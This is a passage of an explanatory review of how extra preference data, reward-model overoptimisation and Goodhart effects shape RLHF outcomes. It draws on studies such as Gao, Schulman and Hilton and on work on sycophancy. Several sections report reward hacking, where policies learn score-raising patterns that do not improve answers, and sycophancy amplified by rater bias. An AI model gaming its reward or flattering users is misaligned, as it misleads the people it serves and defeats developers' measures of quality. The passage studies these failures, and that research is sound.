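The experiment leaves out several things a developer would care about. No human labelled anything, so the "users" were consistent apart from the noise the researchers added. The researchers also didn't train a policy. They used the proxies to choose among answers that an unchanged model had already written, or reweighted those answers to imitate an ideally trained policy, and both methods gave similar curves. They stopped at the value of N where the true reward peaked, which a developer who cannot see the true reward would not know. They increased M only by adding new prompts, always with 300 comparisons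 each. Collecting more judgements on the same prompts could well give a flatter curve.

The theorem and the experiment both cover a single round of data collection from a fixed starting model. A company that retrains its assistant and then collects judgements of the new answers starts each round from a better model. Several rounds might improve the model more than one large batch would, but Aouad and colleagues don't study data collection that adapts to earlier results, which they leave for future work.

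The assumption that rewards follow a bell curve matters less than it might seem. In four of the test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely, the true rewards were lopsided, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, but the overall results still fitted the predicted shape.

### When more prompts stop helping

Developers can add prompts as well as comparisons. Once they have a reward model, policy training needs only prompts, which are easy to take from user logs but contain no new human judgements.

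The early plateau that Hou and colleagues found in 2024 appeared as they added such prompts. They also varied how many answers the policy wrote to each prompt, from 1 to 16. Going from one to four usually helped, and further increases helped much less. With a 9B reward model, a 9B policy averaged 50.7 on five knowledge and reasoning tests before training, 52.3 after training with four answers per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With a 32B reward model, it averaged 53.5 with four answers and 53.6 with sixteen, so switching to the larger reward model raised the average more than quadrupling the number of answers did. Sixteen answers per prompt made the model markedly worse on a test of general chat.

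Larger models also gained less. With the same 32B reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B policy. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit how much the policies improve.

Returns diminished less for the data used to train the reward model itself. Hou and colleagues had 11,000 maths questions and could add data by using more questions or more solutions per question. For the same amount of data, more questions with fewer solutions each produced a better reward model, and its performance was still rising almost linearly when they had used all 11,000. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which is a much cleaner signal than a user's preference. Still, the result fits what Jin and colleagues found with chat logs, where data from many people worked better than the same amount from a few. More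 varied data seems to delay the point at which adding more stops helping.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu et al., 2025) reports that when ByteDance added five million newly collected prompts to an existing set of one million, the model did no better. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then slipped.

To find out why, the researchers examined the reward scores. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference, either a known correct solution or the best of several earlier answers, and a score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts had answers that scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the answers, many were worse than the references. The model being trained had learned to include patterns that raised its score without improving the answer, a problem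 known as reward hacking, and the worst cases had the highest scores.

Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which were harder for the model and harder to exploit. On their more difficult test set, this selection raised the larger model's score from 34.0 to 35.1. When they trained on coding and maths first, the score reached 35.4. When they raised the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% and then to 50%, performance fell.

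That drop is evidence of negative returns, but it was caused by reward hacking. The selection method takes the lowest-scoring prompts first, so a larger share brings in higher-scoring prompts, where reward hacking was more common. The researchers tried this only on their smaller model, which has about 25 billion parameters. On tasks where a program could check the answer, for instance by running the code, scores kept improving throughout training. So new prompts seem to help as long as the reward is higher for good answers than for bad ones.

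### What millions of comparisons improved

Two projects from 2025 added millions of comparisons and reported that the extra data helped. One of them, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used comparisons from real users. It took 15 million pairs of replies from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote replies up or down, and treated the reply with more net votes as the preferred one. The researchers trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, all from Alibaba's Qwen family.

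The choice of site mattered a good deal. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each source, a model trained on StackExchange votes scored 84.4 on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A model trained only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3. Evidently a model can learn a lot about good answers in general from votes on a single subject, so long as the voters know the subject.

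How much the full 15 million pairs helped depended on the test:

- On tests with planted flaws, such as a factual error or a well-written answer to the wrong question, models of every size kept improving.
- On tests with a correct answer, such as maths, coding and science questions, the 72B model kept improving, the 7B model improved on only some of them and the 1.5B model on none.
- On tests of what people or an AI judge preferred, including votes from Arena, no model improved with more data. Some got worse.

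Even the steady improvements were sublinear. Error on the tests with planted flaws followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage, and equal batches of data brought ever smaller gains. A power law is still much more favorable than √(log M), but the two curves describe different quantities. Wang and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicts which of two answers is better, while Aouad and colleagues measured the quality of the best answer a reward model can find among thousands.

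How the models learned partly explains the flat results on preference tests. Early in training, a model could already pick the winner 82% of the time when the longer reply had won, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. The first figure then hardly changed, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Much of what the model learned from the later millions of votes was when not to prefer the longer reply. Arena voters and AI judges often prefer longer, more heavily formatted answers, so a model that has lost this preference agrees with them less.

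The same conflict appears when the reward model chooses among 256 answers. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge picks the better output, the 72B model did best after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to look for concise answers, it kept improving until about 10 million pairs. Style explains only part of this pattern. After Wang and colleagues corrected the preference tests for length and formatting, the 72B model mostly did better than the 7B one, but more data still brought no improvement. They conclude that progress on subjective preferences will depend more on better annotation than on more data.

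Training on 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange votes helped most when developers had little other data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72B model on three smaller preference datasets, with and without this earlier training. On a test of choosing correct maths answers, the earlier training added 7.2 percentage points when the later dataset had about 7,000 comparisons, 5.4 points when it had 100,000 and 3.7 points when it had 800,000. The datasets also differed in quality, so size may not be the only reason for the decline.

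For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking. Their best model trained only on the checked data has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 across seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion. On a test built from human votes on Arena, it scored 77.3, compared with 64.2 for the 70B model.

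In an experiment on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million preference pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a model no better than one trained on the small starting set alone. With checked pairs, scores rose at every stage, and rose most when the largest batch was added. Training on 1.8% of the dataset, about 290,000 pairs, was enough to beat the previous best open model.

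The checking had two stages. In the first, people verified a small set of comparisons, and several language models labelled more of them using similar human-verified examples as a guide. The team trained a reward model on the result, looked for the comparisons it got wrong, and added similar ones to the next round. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. In the second stage, which involved no people, reward models from the first stage checked the remaining millions of pairs, and language models decided the cases where the reward model's preference differed from the original label.

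Human input seems to have mattered most. In a single-round test, filtering the data with language models but no human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then varied the annotators' procedure. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had notes on the task and what a good answer should contain, the score reached 72.1. When they followed the full procedure, which included looking up facts and running code, it reached 74.2.

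A user choosing between two drafts in a chat window is in roughly the same position as the first group of annotators, but is unpaid and less attentive. Even with paid annotators, the gain of 0.4 points was smaller than the differences of up to 0.6 points that the team found between batches of data before relabelling. The same people produced far more useful labels once they could check the answers. This small experiment covered one round of data, but it suggests that the effort behind each judgement can matter more than the number of judgements.

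The team also got a further improvement, from 85.8 to 88.6, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in discarded pairs that had failed the checks and adding them to the training data. Many of the original labels must have been the wrong way round. If a developer had trained on all 40 million pairs with their original labels, some of the data would have cancelled out other data.

### What extra clicks did for search engines

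Search engines have learned from user behaviour for far longer than AI assistants have. Economists have closely studied how much additional user data improves search results, because the question matters in antitrust cases. Google argues that extra data soon stops helping, while its critics reply that smaller rivals can't catch up without Google's data.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal logs from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They picked 43,991 search terms for which Bing had no records from the previous year and followed each for the next twelve months. They measured quality by how often users clicked the top result. This click rate can change for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, people who look up a news event late may only want to check a date and not click at all. So the researchers counted only changes in clicks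 that came from Bing changing the top result.

The fitted curve has an adjustable shape parameter. A value of 0 would mean that every search adds the same amount to the click rate, and a value of 1 would mean that the click rate grows with the logarithm of past searches. The estimate was 0.946, so the curve is very nearly logarithmic. These estimates imply that each doubling of past searches raises the click rate by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Going from one search for a term to two therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

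Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had all of Google's data. In their simulations, this improvement left Google's market share unchanged at 88.9%, partly because users reacted little to changes in result quality. They call this part of their work speculative. It relies on strong assumptions and applies a curve estimated from new search terms to well-established ones.

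Gains from more data shrink much sooner for popular searches than for rare ones, a difference that an average does not show. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. In April 2020, Cliqz ran the same searches through the same algorithm using all of its click data and then smaller fractions, down to 0.1%. People who did not know where the results came from then rated them. Quality levelled off at about 20% of the data for popular searches but was still rising at 100% for rare ones, which made up 74% of the traffic.

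The method probably exaggerates the second result somewhat. To imitate a smaller dataset, Cliqz multiplied each click count by the chosen fraction and rounded down. At 50%, a page with one click lost it, whereas a real dataset half the size would have kept about half of such clicks. Rare searches depend on these small counts more than popular ones do. But the pattern is unlikely to be just an effect of rounding, because Google and Bing, which had far more data, did much better than Cliqz on rare searches and about equally well on popular ones.

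The two studies conflict less than their policy conclusions suggest. On a logarithmic curve, a small search engine that receives a term once a week gains a lot from each additional search, while one as large as Bing gains little. Klein and colleagues favour requiring large search engines to share their data to help entrants like Cliqz, whereas Allcott and colleagues estimate how sharing would affect the second-largest company in the market.

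People seldom send an AI assistant exactly the same request twice, so almost all of its traffic would count as rare by these standards. Much of that traffic may still add little useful new data, because a language model can apply what it learned from one request to similar ones. The model probably learns very little from the thousandth complaint about an overlong email, even if nobody has asked for that particular email before.

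## How optimising against a learned reward turns gains into losses

The √(log M) curve never falls, so it can't explain the drops in quality that ByteDance and Meta saw while their reward models gave high scores. A more likely cause is optimisation pressure, which moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### How selection finds overrated answers

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons between fairly similar answers, and it makes systematic mistakes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI project in which models summarised Reddit posts. The largest reward model tested was sensitive to meaning. When the only fault in a summary was that two people had swapped roles, it scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. But it was also biased towards length. When a labeller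 had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas other people preferred that version 76.4% of the time.

Mistakes like this matter more once a developer starts selecting for high scores. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers are overrated and score higher than all its others. If the developer draws ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of getting an overrated answer rises from 5% to 40%. With fifty draws it is 92%, so the reward model's mistakes decide almost every answer, even though the model is no worse than before. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In their simulation, the proxy was perfect except among its top-scoring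 answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. The true reward still rose and then fell as more answers were drawn.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect more gradually, as the policy drifts towards kinds of answer that were rare or missing in the comparisons.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked "A sponge" from ten answers, but from a hundred it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. A much larger reward model, used as the judge, scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34. From 30,000 answers, however, the small model picked one about potholes that the judge scored slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, and the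 pattern is clear only in averages over many questions.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality with human judges would have taken a very large number of judgements, so Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model instead. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model came from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track its score, which stood in for true quality, throughout optimisation.

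On average, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in true reward, R, is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

for best-of-N and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficient *a* describes the initial gain, and *b* describes how strongly the reward model's errors pull the curve down as *d* grows. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its training data.

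The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the results, and did not derive them from theory. But they settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

### Where the peaks lie

The true reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at

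$$d = \frac{a}{2b}$$

and its height is *a*²/(4*b*). For reinforcement learning the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, which is zero when log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. The peak is therefore at

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}$$

and its height is *b* times that distance.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of answers drawn. It is log N − (N − 1)/N, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With invented coefficients of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

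| Answers drawn (N) | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Sampling six answers gives three-quarters of the best possible gain, and the gain falls back to that level only at about 22,000 answers. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, hardly any product would sample enough answers to lose the whole gain in this example.

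Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy than best-of-N. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. But reinforcement learning also needs far more divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or damage. If its coefficients were also 1 and 0.25, the gain would peak at *d* = 20, or about 400 nats, and reach zero at *d* = 55. Whatever the coefficients, the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak value of *d* for reinforcement learning, compared with twice the peak value for best-of-N.

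A KL value that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the true reward against the proxy reward instead of against the divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Even with a single method, similar divergences can come with very different results. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports on a variant of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output instead of penalising divergence. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without an immediate collapse, while one with 2.8 billion was severely over-optimised at similar divergences.

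In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training early would have, but didn't improve the curve itself. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What more comparisons changed

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them brought almost no gain. Above that threshold, more data gave higher peaks and less over-optimisation. Larger reward models generally improved faster with more data, but they needed almost as much data to pass the threshold.

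Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially. So a product with few ratings can't make up for the shortage by training on each one more often.

The researchers found no simple rule for how *a* and *b* change with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues point out this gap and fill it with the √(log M) curve for the height of the peak.

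In the best-of-N formula, better data can postpone the loss caused by optimisation pressure but doesn't prevent it. Suppose extra comparisons halve *b* in the example above, from 0.25 to 0.125, and leave *a* unchanged. The peak moves from *d* = 2 to *d* = 4, and its height doubles from 1 to 2. The gain now falls to zero at *d* = 8 instead of *d* = 4. A developer who collects more ratings and then trains much harder against the new reward model can still end up past the peak.

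A larger reward model also lowered *b*, which slowed over-optimisation. A larger policy made surprisingly little difference to over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and his colleagues also estimated what it might be worth to collect new judgements and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. If reinforcement learning covers a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the total gain is

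$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

This is *bd* log *k* more than a single round would give. On this formula, the peak after four rounds would be four times as far out and four times as high, because each round stops at its own peak and the gains add up. That is surely too optimistic, because it assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, and the researchers expected the formula to break down if the rounds became too short.

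A more serious limit is that the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the labels were correct by definition. Real users sometimes prefer the worse answer, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out this source of over-optimisation. Their results therefore show that more data helps when the reward model's errors come from too little training data, but give no reason to expect the same when the errors are in the users' judgements.

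### Why noise flattens the curve and other errors bend it

According to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the ways this happens into four types, which Gao and colleagues used to interpret their curves.

Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus a random error, and that the two are independent, follow bell curves and average zero. Among answers with a proxy score of *s*, the average true reward is

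$$s \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

where the two σ² terms are the variances of the true reward and the noise. If they are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is really one point better. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, the answer is half a point better. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. Noise of this kind makes the curve flatter without making it turn down.

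*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which answers best-of-N picks, so a constant error in the learned reward doesn't even flatten the gains.

In extremal Goodhart, a pattern that held in the training data stops holding once the policy moves outside that data. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy will keep adding text long after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the fall in their curves. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

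Causal Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. The researchers expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the measure. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

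Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether noise is harmless depends on how often extreme errors occur. If errors are independent of quality and very large ones are extremely rare (a light-tailed distribution), loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the true reward, provided answers can keep getting better. If very large errors are less rare (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy can reach an enormous average score by occasionally producing an extremely overrated answer. This adds little KL divergence because the policy behaves normally the rest of the time. The true reward can then end up no higher than before training, even if the errors are independent of quality.

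Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores that resembled a bell curve. They also searched for the most overrated text they could find. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have moved 13 nats from its starting point and raised its average score by less than 0.03. These results are fairly reassuring about independent noise in these models, but as they note, real errors are probably not independent of quality. A bias towards long answers is one example.

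Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the true reward can change as a developer optimises against an imperfect reward model. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on where the reward model's errors are, especially whether they are among the highest-scoring answers.

### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same rise and fall. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the penalty β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from their starting point, their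 win rates rose and then fell. The smallest model's win rate fell almost immediately, while the largest model's barely fell under IPO.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The runs are therefore good evidence for a peak, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better. *RePO* (2025) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits a newer preference method, with the gap in implied reward between preferred and rejected answers in place of divergence.

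With a loose penalty, the models trained by Rafailov and colleagues often did best after a quarter of the comparisons and got worse as they trained on the rest. In a single pass of DPO, each further comparison is also a further training step, so the decline may come from more optimisation rather than from harmful data. A tighter penalty might have let the models benefit from the same comparisons.

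The explanation again involves answers that nobody judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and one user prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. DPO fits these two records best when A and B remain equally likely. A policy that writes each half the time satisfies this, but so does one that nearly always writes C and splits the rest evenly between A and B. The comparisons don't include C, so they can't rule out the second policy. In a small artificial task with one recorded preference, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

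### Human judges and newer models

Most of the evidence so far uses a model in place of the user. The same pattern has appeared with human judges, although less often. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisers to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labellers to compare the summaries with reference ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the labellers tended to dislike what the reward model scored highly.

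*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar rise and fall when models learned from human preferences about general requests. Simulated annotators reproduced this pattern only when the researchers made their judgements more variable; plain GPT-4 judgements didn't. Inconsistent labels may therefore make the peak come sooner. They can't be the only cause of the decline, because the curve still turned down when Gao's gold model labelled every pair consistently.

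Human ratings also support the start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and gave more weight to those that a proxy scored highly. The proxy was usually one rater, with the others supplying the true quality. They prove that for small shifts the gain is approximately

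$$A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B\cdot\mathrm{KL}$$

which is the best-of-N formula with *B* in place of −*b*. The size of *A* depends on how closely the proxy follows the human ratings. Including the *B* term reduced the error in forecasts for unseen items by between 6% and 34%. But they tested divergences only up to 0.10, and picking the better of just two answers usually involves about 0.19. Choi and colleagues are careful to say that a negative *B* means the gain is starting to level off, and doesn't predict a later collapse.

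Newer reward models haven't removed the problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds that ordinary best-of-N improves and then gets worse as N grows. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used Qwen3 language models as judges to train other Qwen3 models to write stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, provided the gold ratings. In one run, the policy's Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the peak version would beat the final one in about 85% of the gold judge's comparisons.

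A more accurate judge didn't reliably produce a better policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold labels more often than judges that answered directly, but policies trained with the direct judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge was 82.3% accurate by the end of its own training, but an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy worked better as a source of rewards. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories doesn't measure how well a judge rates the new stories a policy learns to write.

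Stronger regularisation wasn't always safer, either. With one direct judge, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. At 0.1, the policy stayed close to its starting point and missed most of the available gain, so a developer worried about over-optimisation can also stop too early.

The gold judge in this study is a direct judge from the same model family, so it may favour the policies that direct judges trained. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different and larger Qwen3 model to compare the two kinds of policy, it preferred the ones direct judges had trained in only 42 of 80 cases. Policies could also earn high gold ratings while producing repetitive stories. In one setting where direct judging had won, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. The gold judge compared stories one pair at a time, so it couldn't penalise that repetition,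 but someone who asked for several stories would soon notice it.

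## Why more data does not remove a bias towards agreement

More comparisons helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where every label was correct by definition, but users' judgements can be wrong in a consistent direction. If users tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a larger dataset contains the same tendency, and the reward model learns it more accurately.

### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

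Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into variance, which comes from the luck of the sample, and bias, which every sample shares. For an average of *n* independent judgements,

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

Collecting more judgements reduces the random error in an estimate but not its bias. If well-informed judges would split evenly between two answers but users pick the more agreeable one 60% of the time, a developer who estimates the informed split from 100 users' votes will typically be off by 11.1 percentage points. With 10,000 votes the typical error is 10.0 points, and further votes barely change it.

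Models can still learn fairly well from data with random errors, as Aouad and colleagues found with their noisy labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) compared random errors with patterned ones by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. With 30% of pairs swapped at random, the smaller of two reward models still picked the preferred answer more than 61% of the time. Swapping the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart removed nearly everything both models could learn, while swapping the easiest 30% did much less harm. Random swaps leave most close calls correctly labelled, but swapping the hardest pairs mislabels all of the closest ones, and more data of the same kind would not supply correct labels for them.

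Human ratings contain errors that do not cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators whose ratings were least consistent from two public datasets. The majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors had cancelled out, those averages would have barely changed.

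A bias can persist as a dataset grows even if it affects only some raters. If a fraction *f* of judgements lean towards one kind of answer by an amount δ, the whole dataset leans by *f*δ, whatever its size. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this model to explore the untested hypothesis that stress shifts the preferences of paid raters. If a fifth of judgements lean by 15 percentage points, the dataset leans by 3 points. Raters who work under the same conditions may also make the same errors, which makes their combined judgements less informative. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200 raters, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

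### Do raters favour agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) supplied the first evidence for the hypothesis that human judgements cause sycophancy. It credited the hypothesis to Ajeya Cotra (2021) and to Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022). The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs.

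A statistical model then predicted the human choices from those features alone. It got 71.3% right on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped.

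When a user is wrong, an answer that agrees with them is more appealing because it agrees but less appealing because it is untrue, so this analysis does not settle whether people prefer it to a correction. To find out, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that agreed with the misconception and one that explained the mistake. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because each was the best of 4,096 attempts.

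In a study by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers tended to prefer answers that corrected a misconception over answers that agreed with it, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues point out that if people reliably preferred the truth, a developer could improve the reward model simply by collecting more of their judgements. Given the results on hard misconceptions, they doubted that non-expert feedback alone would eliminate sycophancy.

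### How training amplifies a small preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a preference for agreement in comparison data affects a model's behaviour. It assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to make the best possible use of them, and an optimiser that finds the best policy. Sycophancy can still rise under these assumptions, even though they rule out any error caused by too little data.

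Suppose a user states a false belief in a question, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. For simplicity, all agreeing answers in this example have the same reward, as do all correcting answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for agreeing answers is then higher by log 1.5, or 0.405.

Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5<sup>β</sup>, where β is the optimisation pressure. This β is one divided by the penalty strength that the same letter stood for earlier, so a larger β now means a weaker penalty. If the model agreed with the false belief in 30% of its answers to begin with, the results are:

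| Optimisation pressure (β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 58 | 96% |

At β = 5 the model agrees in 76% of its answers, although raters preferred agreement in only 60% of comparisons.

A developer who sees this might collect more data. For *n* comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is

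$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \times 0.6 \times 0.4}}$$

The standard error of the estimated log-odds is 0.20 for 100 comparisons and 0.02 for 10,000, while the true log-odds stay at 0.405. At β = 5, the 95% range for the trained model's agreement rate is 31% to 96% with 100 comparisons and 73% to 80% with 10,000. The extra data mainly rule out the possibility that, by luck, the model barely changes.

A cap on KL divergence does little to prevent sycophancy unless it is very tight. In this example, going from 30% agreement to 76% takes only 0.46 nats. Agreeing every time would take 1.2 nats, about as much as picking the best of eight answers. Aouad and colleagues advise raising the divergence budget as the data grow, which makes sense if the judgements are right on average. If they are biased towards agreement, a larger budget also allows the policy to become more sycophantic.

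### What decides the direction

The example is a special case of a theorem that allows answers to have any rewards. Let *A* be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. After training, the agreement rate is the average of *A* with each answer weighted by e<sup>βr</sup>. Subtracting the original rate gives

$$\text{change in agreement rate} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\ e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

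where the covariance and the average are both over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have above-average weights. In the example at β = 1, with the reward for corrections set to zero, the covariance is 0.105 and the average weight is 1.15. Dividing one by the other gives the rise of nine points, from 30% to 39%.

Training has little agreement to amplify in a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs. If a model agreed with them in 1% of its answers, the same reward gap would raise that to 1.5% at β = 1 and 7% at β = 5. Confidence in the facts therefore protects a model fairly well, at least under moderate optimization pressure.

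Since the covariance depends on the starting model's answers, the same reward model can make some models more sycophantic and others less. Sharma and colleagues saw mixed results when they asked models about poems that the user had attributed to the wrong poet. Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model made an earlier Claude less likely to repeat the error, while the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 made the model more likely to repeat it. The training method and prompts also differed, so the starting model may not fully explain the mixed results.

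Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for best-of-N, in which only the ranking of the answers matters. In the simplified example, best-of-N returns an agreeing answer unless all N candidates are corrections, so the agreement rate is 1 − 0.7<sup>N</sup>, or 76% for four candidates and 94% for eight. The rates would be the same if raters preferred agreement only 51% of the time, because agreeing answers would still rank higher. Real answers differ in many other ways that would often outweigh such a small preference.

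### Why a win rate can mislead

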